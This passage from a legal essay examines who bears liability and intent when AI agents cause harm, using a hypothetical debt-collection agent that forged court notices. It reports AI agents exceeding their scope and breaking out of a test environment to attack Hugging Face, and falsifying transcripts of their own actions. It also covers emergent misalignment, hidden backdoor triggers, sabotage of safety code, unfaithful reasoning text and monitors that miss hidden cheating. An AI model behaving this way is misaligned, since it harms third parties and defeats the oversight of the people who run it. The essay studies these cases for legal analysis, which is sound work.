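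Later methods improved on these results. In September 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* had a model propose a correction at each suspected step and predict whether it would have made the run succeed. This method found the step responsible for the failure in 47 per cent of the runs from automatically generated teams and 29 per cent of those from a more complex, hand-built system. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported a method that traces how an error spreads from step to step. It found the responsible step more often than any other method in the comparison, but every method was still markedly worse at finding the step than at naming the agent.

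The labels have also improved. For a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs, described in *ReCast* (2026), researchers took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept only those that then failed, so they know what caused each failure without relying on someone's reading of the log. Even so, some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). *BLADE* (2026) tests its method without giving it the correct answer to the original task, which is closer to the situation of an investigator who knows that something went wrong but not what the agent should have done. *FALAT* (2026) also counts near misses, reporting how often its method comes within one to five steps of the right one. A near miss is useful to an engineer, but in an AI chain the neighbouring step may belong to a different company.

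These tools are tested on a narrower question than the one a court must decide. The "agents" in the tests are usually parts of one system, so tracing a failure to the planner does not identify which company is responsible. Each test also has one agent at fault, while the law can hold several parties liable for the same harm. Finally, the tests start from a failed task. The debt-collection agent did what the user asked and brought in money by Friday, so a search for the step that made it fail might find nothing.

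For now, such a tool is best used to decide where to look. An expert can then change the suspected step, rerun the agent many times and see whether the harm still occurs.

### What a fine-tuner could have foreseen

The log of the forgeries is weak evidence of what the fine-tuner should have expected when it released the model months earlier. That depends on the fine-tuner's own tests and on what people in its field knew. The most relevant research is on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others.

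Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave seriously objectionable answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, including some that recommended AI enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1.

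The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The apparent deception seems to have mattered too. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers have since offered partial explanations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that the training strengthened a pattern inside the model associated with villainous characters, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the damage. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that models learn general misbehaviour more readily than misbehaviour confined to one subject, and that the general kind is more stable.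 The effect also occurs without deliberately bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials.

Before February 2025, a fine-tuner could reasonably say nobody expected this. Soligo and colleagues mention a survey in which experts failed to predict the original result. In England, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) would support that defence. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, because the first printed warning about such cracks appeared in 1951. Lord Denning said judges must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

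The same reasoning counts against a company that trains a model today. American courts expect manufacturers to keep up with research. In the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. In the European Union, a manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect if no one could have discovered it given the state of scientific knowledge. The Court of Justice has held that only knowledge accessible at the time counts, and an article in *Nature* is about as accessible as research gets.

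Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions put that kind of harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". They add that a deployer cannot rely on the unpredictability of a particular agent, because only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable. They are right about what a company ought to know, but publication does not prove that anyone at the company read reports of these incidents, so it supports a negligence claim much better than a charge that requires knowledge. An email in which one engineer sent another such a report would be better evidence of knowledge for a prosecutor.

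Foreseeability also depends largely on how a judge describes the kind of harm. If it is "deceptive behaviour outside the task the model was trained for", the research makes it foreseeable. If it is "forging court documents", the research helps the victims much less. The fine-tuner trained its model to be persistent, which is not wrong in itself and has little in common with hiding security flaws. Its position would be worse if it had trained the model on real collectors' letters that bluffed about legal action. Either way, after 2025 a careful fine-tuner would test for more than the behaviour it was trying to teach, and would do so under conditions its customers are likely to create, such as a deadline and a debtor who refuses to pay.

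### A full log and no obvious culprit

Better records do not always settle who is responsible. In one case described by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting individual emails, and it eventually disabled its own email client. Its owner could no longer use the client, but the secret message remained accessible.

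The team published the full chat logs, so there is little doubt about what happened. Four parties contributed to the result, and none of them intended it. The stranger asked for one email to disappear and did not ask the agent to disable anything. The owner had given the agent broad control of its computer without limiting whose requests it would carry out. The makers of the software that ran the agent had allowed this, and the company that trained the model had produced one that responded to a small problem with a drastic step.

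A negligence claim would probably focus on the owner and the software's makers, because either could have required the owner's approval for a drastic change. But the owner is also the victim, which would reduce what he could recover. The stranger is harder to excuse than a user who gives a lawful instruction, because he meddled with someone else's agent, though he did so as part of an experiment.

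In another of the team's cases, a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's and opened a new private conversation, and the agent followed his instructions as if he were the owner. Names in a log therefore need checking, since the text of this conversation would suggest that the owner had given the orders, while an account number or login record would show otherwise. Some instructions may have no human author, because software like this can prompt an agent on a schedule, in this case every half hour.

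### The break-in at Hugging Face

The record of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is extensive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

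Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages in an internal system that other agents also used, and asked for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted there, and eventually about 1,200 did.

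This collaboration was unplanned but soon became organised. One agent with a large remaining budget took over another's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the message board for some hours.

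METR saw no instruction for the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together. One of the OpenAI researchers it interviewed said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but METR had no mandate to look into that. The training records may therefore be better evidence of the attack's cause than the agents' messages.

To find out why the agents joined, METR had a language model read the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model, which could assign an agent more than one motive, found an interest in the test's scoring program in 97 cases, a search for solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. They had already worked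 out the required answers, but in their reasoning text they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. The program did not check this, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would probably have guessed that they were stealing answers.

METR says it did not have time to check the classifications closely. The model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and it tended to accept the agents' point of view uncritically. METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. OpenAI also decided what data to provide and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says any important removals were noted.

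In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, so that the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Messages that agents had left each other in June were also lost before the attack, because OpenAI erased them on 6 July when it replaced the system after a security problem. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the agents, so METR could not rerun those agents under different conditions.

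In July, METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains little about the agents' motives. It treats talk of "rogue" AI as a distraction and focuses on what the company knew and did.

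According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models during testing, tested them in an environment they could escape, and assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it obstructed the state's investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena that the state served at the end of September. The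 state complains that it received little in response beyond public material and redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state's two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and generally doesn't require proof of intent. It carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The second is public nuisance, a wrong that endangers the community. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes with actual knowledge that it was dangerous. OpenAI's case concerns testing rather than promotion, but the state's lawyers were careful to plead that the company acted "knowingly".

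OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson, quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, says the company has published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

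The first part of this answer has limited legal value. If every company has seen the problem, it was easier to foresee. What other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but American courts do not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug crews without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A judge may decide that OpenAI's improvements since July make a sweeping order unnecessary, but those improvements do not show that it took enough care beforehand.

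The words "ignored or missed" could describe either recklessness or negligence, depending on whether OpenAI's staff understood the warnings. METR's timeline partly supports both readings. An agent gained administrator access to the shared system on 26 June. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, fixed the weakness it found and replaced the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within a day agents were sending each other messages again. OpenAI had responded to the first problem, so it is hard to say that it simply ignored the warnings. But it had also learned, less than two weeks before the attack, that its agents could break out of the limits it had set. To decide between recklessness and negligence, a court would need to see what the engineers wrote to each other before they approved the restart, which the agents' transcripts can't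 show.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit group had already sued OpenAI over the attack and made a similar claim about what OpenAI knew. Neither suit involves knowledge divided among several companies, because OpenAI trained the models, set the task and ran the testing environment.

### Reasoning text as evidence of purpose

One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." If a human employee had written that, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of intent. But an AI agent has no intent in law, so its reasoning text can only help explain what happened or show what a person who read it knew.

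A model's reasoning text may be an incomplete explanation of its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the settings their reasoning text mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

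Reasoning text can still reveal a lot. In a 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported using one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning text and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A court that relies on reasoning text therefore needs to know whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote there.

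Models do not yet seem very good at disguising their reasoning on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions on how to write its reasoning text about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for its final answers. The Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this. At least a fifth of the agents considered tampering with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in changing their reasoning text, where they openly discussed the tampering. METR was not sure why, but one of its suggestions was that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, which fits what Baker and colleagues found.

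These findings suggest that reasoning text is better evidence that something was a factor than that it was not. If the debt-collection agent wrote that debtors ignore reminders but pay when a court writes to them, that is good evidence that it produced the notices to frighten people. If it wrote only that it was "preparing a standard template", that is weak evidence that it had no such aim.

An expert can also test the explanation, which is impossible with a human defendant. Suppose the expert runs the agent 100 more times with the same instructions, but adds that polite reminders work just as well as legal notices. If the forgeries fall from 60 to 3, the notices were a means of getting paid. If there are still 58, the agent may have been copying the first template it found, even if it gave a different reason in its reasoning text. The expert would need the same version of the model and would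 have to rule out that it behaved differently because it detected the test.

Neither result would show that the user meant to deceive anyone. But suppose the agent's reasoning text from the first morning includes a plan to impersonate a court, and access records show that a manager had the page open for six minutes before approving the next batch. The manager could hardly claim not to have known what the notices were, even if the plan didn't accurately explain why the agent wrote them.

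## Proposals for attributing intent across a chain

If the records in the debt case show that nobody knew about the forged notices, no one is to blame under the ordinary rules on fraud. Scholars have suggested that courts could instead trace what each person in the chain did intend, use the agent's design and behaviour as a substitute for intent, judge everyone by an objective standard, or treat the separate parties as one. None of these proposals is law, though all borrow from existing law.

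### Tracing human intent through the layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases a theory of liability on the fact that every machine-learning system starts with a person who decides what it should learn to do well. He argues that people intend the steps that lead to an AI system's harm, though he accepts that they rarely intend the harm itself. He sorts these steps into five layers, numbered zero to four.

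| Layer | What people decide | Who decides it in the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system learns to maximise or minimise | The developer, and the fine-tuner for the extra training |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the model's structure and the feedback it gets | The developer and the fine-tuner |
| 2. Deployment | Where the system runs, for whom and with what safeguards | The fine-tuner and the user |
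| 3. User interaction | The instructions | The user |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether anyone watches for harm and corrects it | The user, and the fine-tuner if it runs the service |

The tool provider does not clearly fit any layer, because it neither trains nor instructs the agent. Once someone has complained, it probably belongs in the last layer.

Hilbert would have a court decide at each layer whether it can attribute the conduct to a party's intention, whether that party's choices foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear. A party is more culpable the more specifically it intended the output. In the debt case, nobody intended forgery, but the fine-tuner intended persistence and would probably bear the largest share if the training made forgery much more common. The user would come next, for setting a deadline and providing no supervision. Hilbert leaves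 it to the ordinary rules of comparative fault to turn this ranking into percentages.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applies the "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it because they are free to refuse it. The agent need not follow the model's recommendation, and nobody has to use the agent. Most of the blame would therefore fall on the agent's owner and the user, and little on the developer.

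But being free to refuse the agent helps only a user who knows what they are accepting, and this user could not see how the fine-tuner had trained it. Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere in the chain might change how responsibility is divided. He also relies on terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the user, but those terms cannot bind 300 debtors who never agreed to them.

### Whether a designer intends rare results

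Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die intends the odds but no particular roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. The chance of this in five rolls is about 0.08 per cent (Hilbert's figure of 0.01 per cent is for one chosen number), and a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chose the process that makes some words more likely than others, but not the words any user receives.

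Choosing to risk a harm is still different from intending it. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. By that standard, a user who chose forgery as a way to get paid could not deny intending it, but here the agent chose it. Anscombe also held that an act may be intentional under one description and not under another. The user intentionally set an agent to collect its invoices. "Sending forged court notices" describes part of the same event, but the user didn't know that, and so did not intend it under that description.

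Intent is harder to attribute when an agent does many jobs. Suppose a fine-tuned agent forges documents in 1 job in 1,000. Over 10,000 jobs, the fine-tuner should expect about ten forgeries, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 22,000. A fine-tuner who knows this rate is practically certain that someone will be cheated, and American tort law often treats such certainty as intent.

But a car maker is just as certain that some of its customers will die in crashes. The Restatement (Third) of Torts does not treat those deaths as intentional, because it limits the rule to defendants who are substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group in one area. People who might receive a forged notice are scattered and unknown, so the fine-tuner's statistical certainty would normally not count as intent. This changes if the fine-tuner learns that one customer's agent is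 forging notices now.

Hilbert argues that liability does not require anyone to have intended the specific output, as long as people's deliberate choices made that category of output foreseeable. He would grade those choices on the familiar scale from purpose down to negligence. This is sound, but it makes the theory mostly about recklessness and negligence, since it uses intention only to identify who made a choice and foresight to decide how much they are to blame for it. He goes too far when he claims that unexpected behaviour "deepens" a person's responsibility for the goal it serves. On that view, the forgery would make the user more to blame for an ordinary instruction to collect invoices.

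Courts have already traced intent through software in simpler cases. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), computer programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. Whether the trades were valid depended on what one of the traders had known, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what that trader's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. That worked because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result. A language model's developer cannot find the forged notices by reading its code.

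### Paying from a pool

Hilbert concedes that shares are hard to prove when several companies contribute to one system, and suggests borrowing from American schemes for other risks. One is the law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which makes a polluter pay for all the damage unless it proves that it should pay for only part. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a chemical distributor had polluted a site in California, part of which it leased from two railways. The trial judge multiplied the railways' shares of the land (19 per cent), the time (45 per cent) and the pollution (two thirds), which gave about 6 per cent, and raised the result to 9 per cent to allow for error. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that figure.

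Nothing in the debt case is as easy to measure as land. The same decision is also hard to reconcile with a theory that spreads responsibility widely. Shell supplied the chemicals and knew that some spilled during delivery, but the Court held that Shell owed nothing because it had not intended to dispose of them.

The other schemes are closer to insurance. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a federal fund that compensates people injured by vaccines, and in about 60 per cent of its awards the government settles without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must contribute to a common pool. If a similar fund charged six cents on each of a million jobs done by AI agents, it would raise $60,000, enough to repay all 300 debtors without investigating anyone's state of mind.

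Careless fine-tuners pay the same flat charge as careful ones, so the charge does nothing to prevent the next forgery. Hilbert presents these funds as a complement to liability for fault, and a fund could repay the victims first and then sue whoever was careless. Deciding who deserves the protection is harder. Congress created the vaccine scheme partly to keep companies making vaccines, and it may not want to do the same for automated debt collection.

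### Using the system's design as evidence

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system to infer what the people behind it were responsible for. The goals built into the system would stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. They call this a legal fiction, since the system has no intent of its own.

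One proposal uses a graph to divide responsibility. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and an arrow runs from each party to any other it influenced. The court labels each arrow with the kind of influence and gives it a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light.

In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy copyrighted material. Suppose the developer's documents show that it rewarded the agent for gathering data quickly and made legal compliance a lower priority. Suppose also that the developer's own tests found infringement, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. In that case, the arrow from the developer is heavy. The arrow from the user is light, but becomes heavy if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

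The table applies the method to the debt case, with some facts added.

| Arrow to the agent from | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuner | It rewarded the agent for payments collected, saw fake threats in tests and put no check on outgoing letters | Heavy |
| The user | It set a deadline and never looked at the notices | Moderate |
| The developer | It warned customers that its model sometimes fabricates documents | Light |
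| The tool provider | It carried the messages without reading them | Light |

Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a design keeps users ignorant, responsibility should move to the company that designed it. By this reasoning, the user would bear less responsibility if the fine-tuner's software showed only the payments received and hid the letters.

One objection is that a court that marks the fine-tuner's arrow "heavy" has already decided that the fine-tuner was seriously at fault, so the graph only records that decision. Mukherjee and Chang largely accept this. They say that judges and juries would have to set the weights, as they already weigh costs against risks in negligence cases, and that the graph gives the inquiry a structure.

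A more serious difficulty concerns foresight. They suggest that a developer who trains a system on data describing a risk should not be able to plead ignorance of it. But a large language model has trained on accounts of nearly every known fraud, so its developer would have constructive knowledge of them all. They reply that the method is not strict liability, because nobody is at fault if neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions revealed the danger. That exception would shrink as models improve, and may not last, because a capable model can predict almost any misuse of itself when asked.

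Their account of copyright also needs revision. They finished the article on 4 March 2026, three weeks before *Cox v. Sony*, and they treat evidence of what a supplier knew as a basis for contributory infringement. Since that decision, such evidence is not enough by itself. The method is most useful to a victim's lawyer as a list of documents to demand, such as reward functions, internal risk warnings and records of safeguards the company considered and rejected.

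### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable results of what they do. They add that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent in place of a human one. If the user had employed a clerk who forged the notices to collect its debts, the user would normally be liable to the victims in both the United States and England, even if it knew nothing about the forgery. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it was innocent and gained nothing. Under Ayres and Balkin's principle, the user owes the debtors their $60,000.

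But an employer chooses, trains and supervises its clerk, while the user bought an agent that someone else had trained. A better comparison may be a worker on loan. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to another company, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable as his employer. In the debt case, the user told the agent which debts to collect, and the fine-tuner's training shaped how it collected them. English courts can sometimes hold both employers liable for a worker on loan, and it seems right to hold both the user and the fine-tuner liable here.

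Krook would extend strict liability into the criminal law. Users, and any people an agent hires, would be liable for risks that are common knowledge. If the public already knew that AI agents forge documents, the user in the debt case would be guilty, and so would a courier the agent had hired to deliver the notices. Developers would be strictly liable only for risks to society as a whole, and losses of $200 each to 300 people would be very unlikely to qualify. Krook has no separate category for fine-tuners, though a court might treat one as a developer.

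One model for this is the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales. A tiger's keeper is liable for the damage it does whether or not he knew it was dangerous, but a dog's keeper is generally liable without fault only if he knew of the trait that made it dangerous. An agent with no history of forgery is more like the dog. Such a test would lose much of the advantage of strict liability because, as Krook admits, it would probably depend on foreseeability in practice.

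Punishing people who did nothing wrong is also hard to defend. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse where the tenants smoked cannabis without her knowledge. The House of Lords quashed her conviction for managing premises used for that purpose, because courts presume that Parliament does not mean to criminalize people who have no guilty mind. Krook replies that strict liability makes people vigilant, as it does for companies that handle dangerous chemicals. But a courier, unlike a chemical company, can't pay for vigilance and can do little except refuse the job.

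The United Kingdom already has a milder alternative. Since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Parliament would have to extend the offence to cover AI agents, which are not "persons", and many debt collectors are too small for it to apply to them. But the extended offence would be preferable to Krook's version because it would leave a careful company with a defence.

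For developers, Krook also draws on an Australian theory called *systems intentionality*, under which a company's systems and policies reveal its state of mind. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college had dropped two enrolment checks although it knew the risk that recruiters would sign up unsuitable students. Krook cites passages in which two judges of Australia's High Court discussed attributing automated processes to a company when its senior people authorised the system that produced them. If the fine-tuner's managers had removed a check on outgoing letters because it slowed collections, that decision would be good evidence that the fine-tuner, though no other party, was reckless, even if no manager ever saw a forged notice.

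### Pooling what different people know

American courts have sometimes added together what different employees of one company know. In 1983 and 1984 a customer of the Bank of New England made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by handing over several smaller cheques at once. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions of that size, but it did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction. The court thought a company that divides its work into small pieces should not escape liability just because its knowledge is divided too.

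This *collective knowledge doctrine* has limits. Pooling what employees knew did not by itself prove that the bank had meant to break the law. To find wilfulness, which the offence also required, the First Circuit relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties and that some employees had understood them. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit held that a securities fraud case depends on the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the false statement. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government combine what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

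English courts are even stricter. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, relatives of the dead argued that several people's faults could be added up to make the company guilty of manslaughter, but Lord Justice Bingham rejected the argument.

If a court pooled the parties' knowledge in the debt case anyway, all of them would count as having foreseen the forgery, because anyone who knew about the model's fabrications, the fine-tuner's training and the Friday deadline would have expected it.

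The justification for pooling knowledge mostly disappears when the parties are strangers. A company can create reporting lines, so it is partly responsible if its staff don't tell each other what they know. It also profits from their work. The user can't make the developer's engineers share what they know, and may never have heard of them. The engineers' contracts may even require them to keep that information confidential. Pooling would therefore make each party guilty on the basis of facts it could not have learned.

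A defender of pooling could answer that the parties chose to do business without exchanging warnings. This argument is somewhat persuasive where the law requires them to share information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. If the developer withheld a known tendency to fabricate documents, a court could fairly hold it responsible for the fine-tuner's ignorance. But the developer would be responsible for its own failure to warn, which negligence law can address without treating the two companies as having a single state of mind.

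### When several parties act as one

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a stricter account of when a group can have a view of its own. Suppose a company's policy is to withdraw its agent if the agent is sending false notices and the fault is hard to fix. One of its three directors believes both conditions are met. The second believes the notices are false but the fault is easy to fix, and the third believes the notices are genuine but a fault would be hard to fix. If the directors vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one, so the company must withdraw the agent even though two of the three directors think it should stay.

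The company has a real view because it has a procedure for making decisions and people who will carry them out. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit hold such a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake and controls what happens. The parties in the debt case never faced a choice together. On this account the chain is not an agent, though the fine-tuner and the user's firm may each be one.

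Some lawyers would make the parties jointly liable without claiming that they share a mind. American regulators can hold related companies liable as a *common enterprise* if they operate as one business, for example by sharing owners, offices and bank accounts. In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck proposed a version of this for driverless cars, and Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart discussed it in 2019 as an option for AI in medicine. If a diagnostic system injured a patient, the hospital, the doctor and the companies that made the system would share the loss, and the patient would not have to prove which was at fault. In the debt case, all four parties would jointly owe the victims $60,000.

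The theory seems unfair to the tool provider, which would have to pay for a fraud it could not see. The theory's supporters could say the provider can buy insurance, raise its fees or ask its customers for an indemnity, while a debtor can do none of these. The argument is more persuasive in a hospital, where everyone knows the system is there to treat patients and can negotiate in advance over who pays. A messaging company with 100,000 customers does not share an enterprise with each of them in any ordinary sense.

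*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison with a firm to the AI agents instead of the companies behind them. Corporate law can hold a firm liable as a single entity, and the paper suggests similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents whose combined actions do harm. It also proposes linking each agent's digital identity to a verified legal owner and requiring agents to deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks. If the debt-collection agent had deposited a $45,000 bond, each victim could recover $150 from the bond without suing anyone.

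A firm exists because people registered it, gave it assets and appointed directors, but a group of agents may form and dissolve within an afternoon, and its owners could use it to shield themselves from liability. The link to a legal owner partly solves this, because victims would know whom to sue for the remaining $50 each, but they would still need a rule that makes the owner liable. If the agents have several owners who have never met, the court again has to attribute intent across parties who never coordinated.

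The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility of legal personality for AI in *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper published in July 2025. The paper makes no proposals for reform. It describes how autonomous and opaque systems can leave gaps in which no person is liable, including where a claim or an offence depends on someone's state of mind. The Commission calls legal personality a radical option and doubts that present systems are advanced enough to justify it, but considers it worth discussing because the technology is changing quickly.

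The Commission has since begun a more conventional project, a review of product liability that includes how the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should apply to software and AI. Extending the Act to software could help the man with the flooded home, but not the debtors, whose loss is purely financial.
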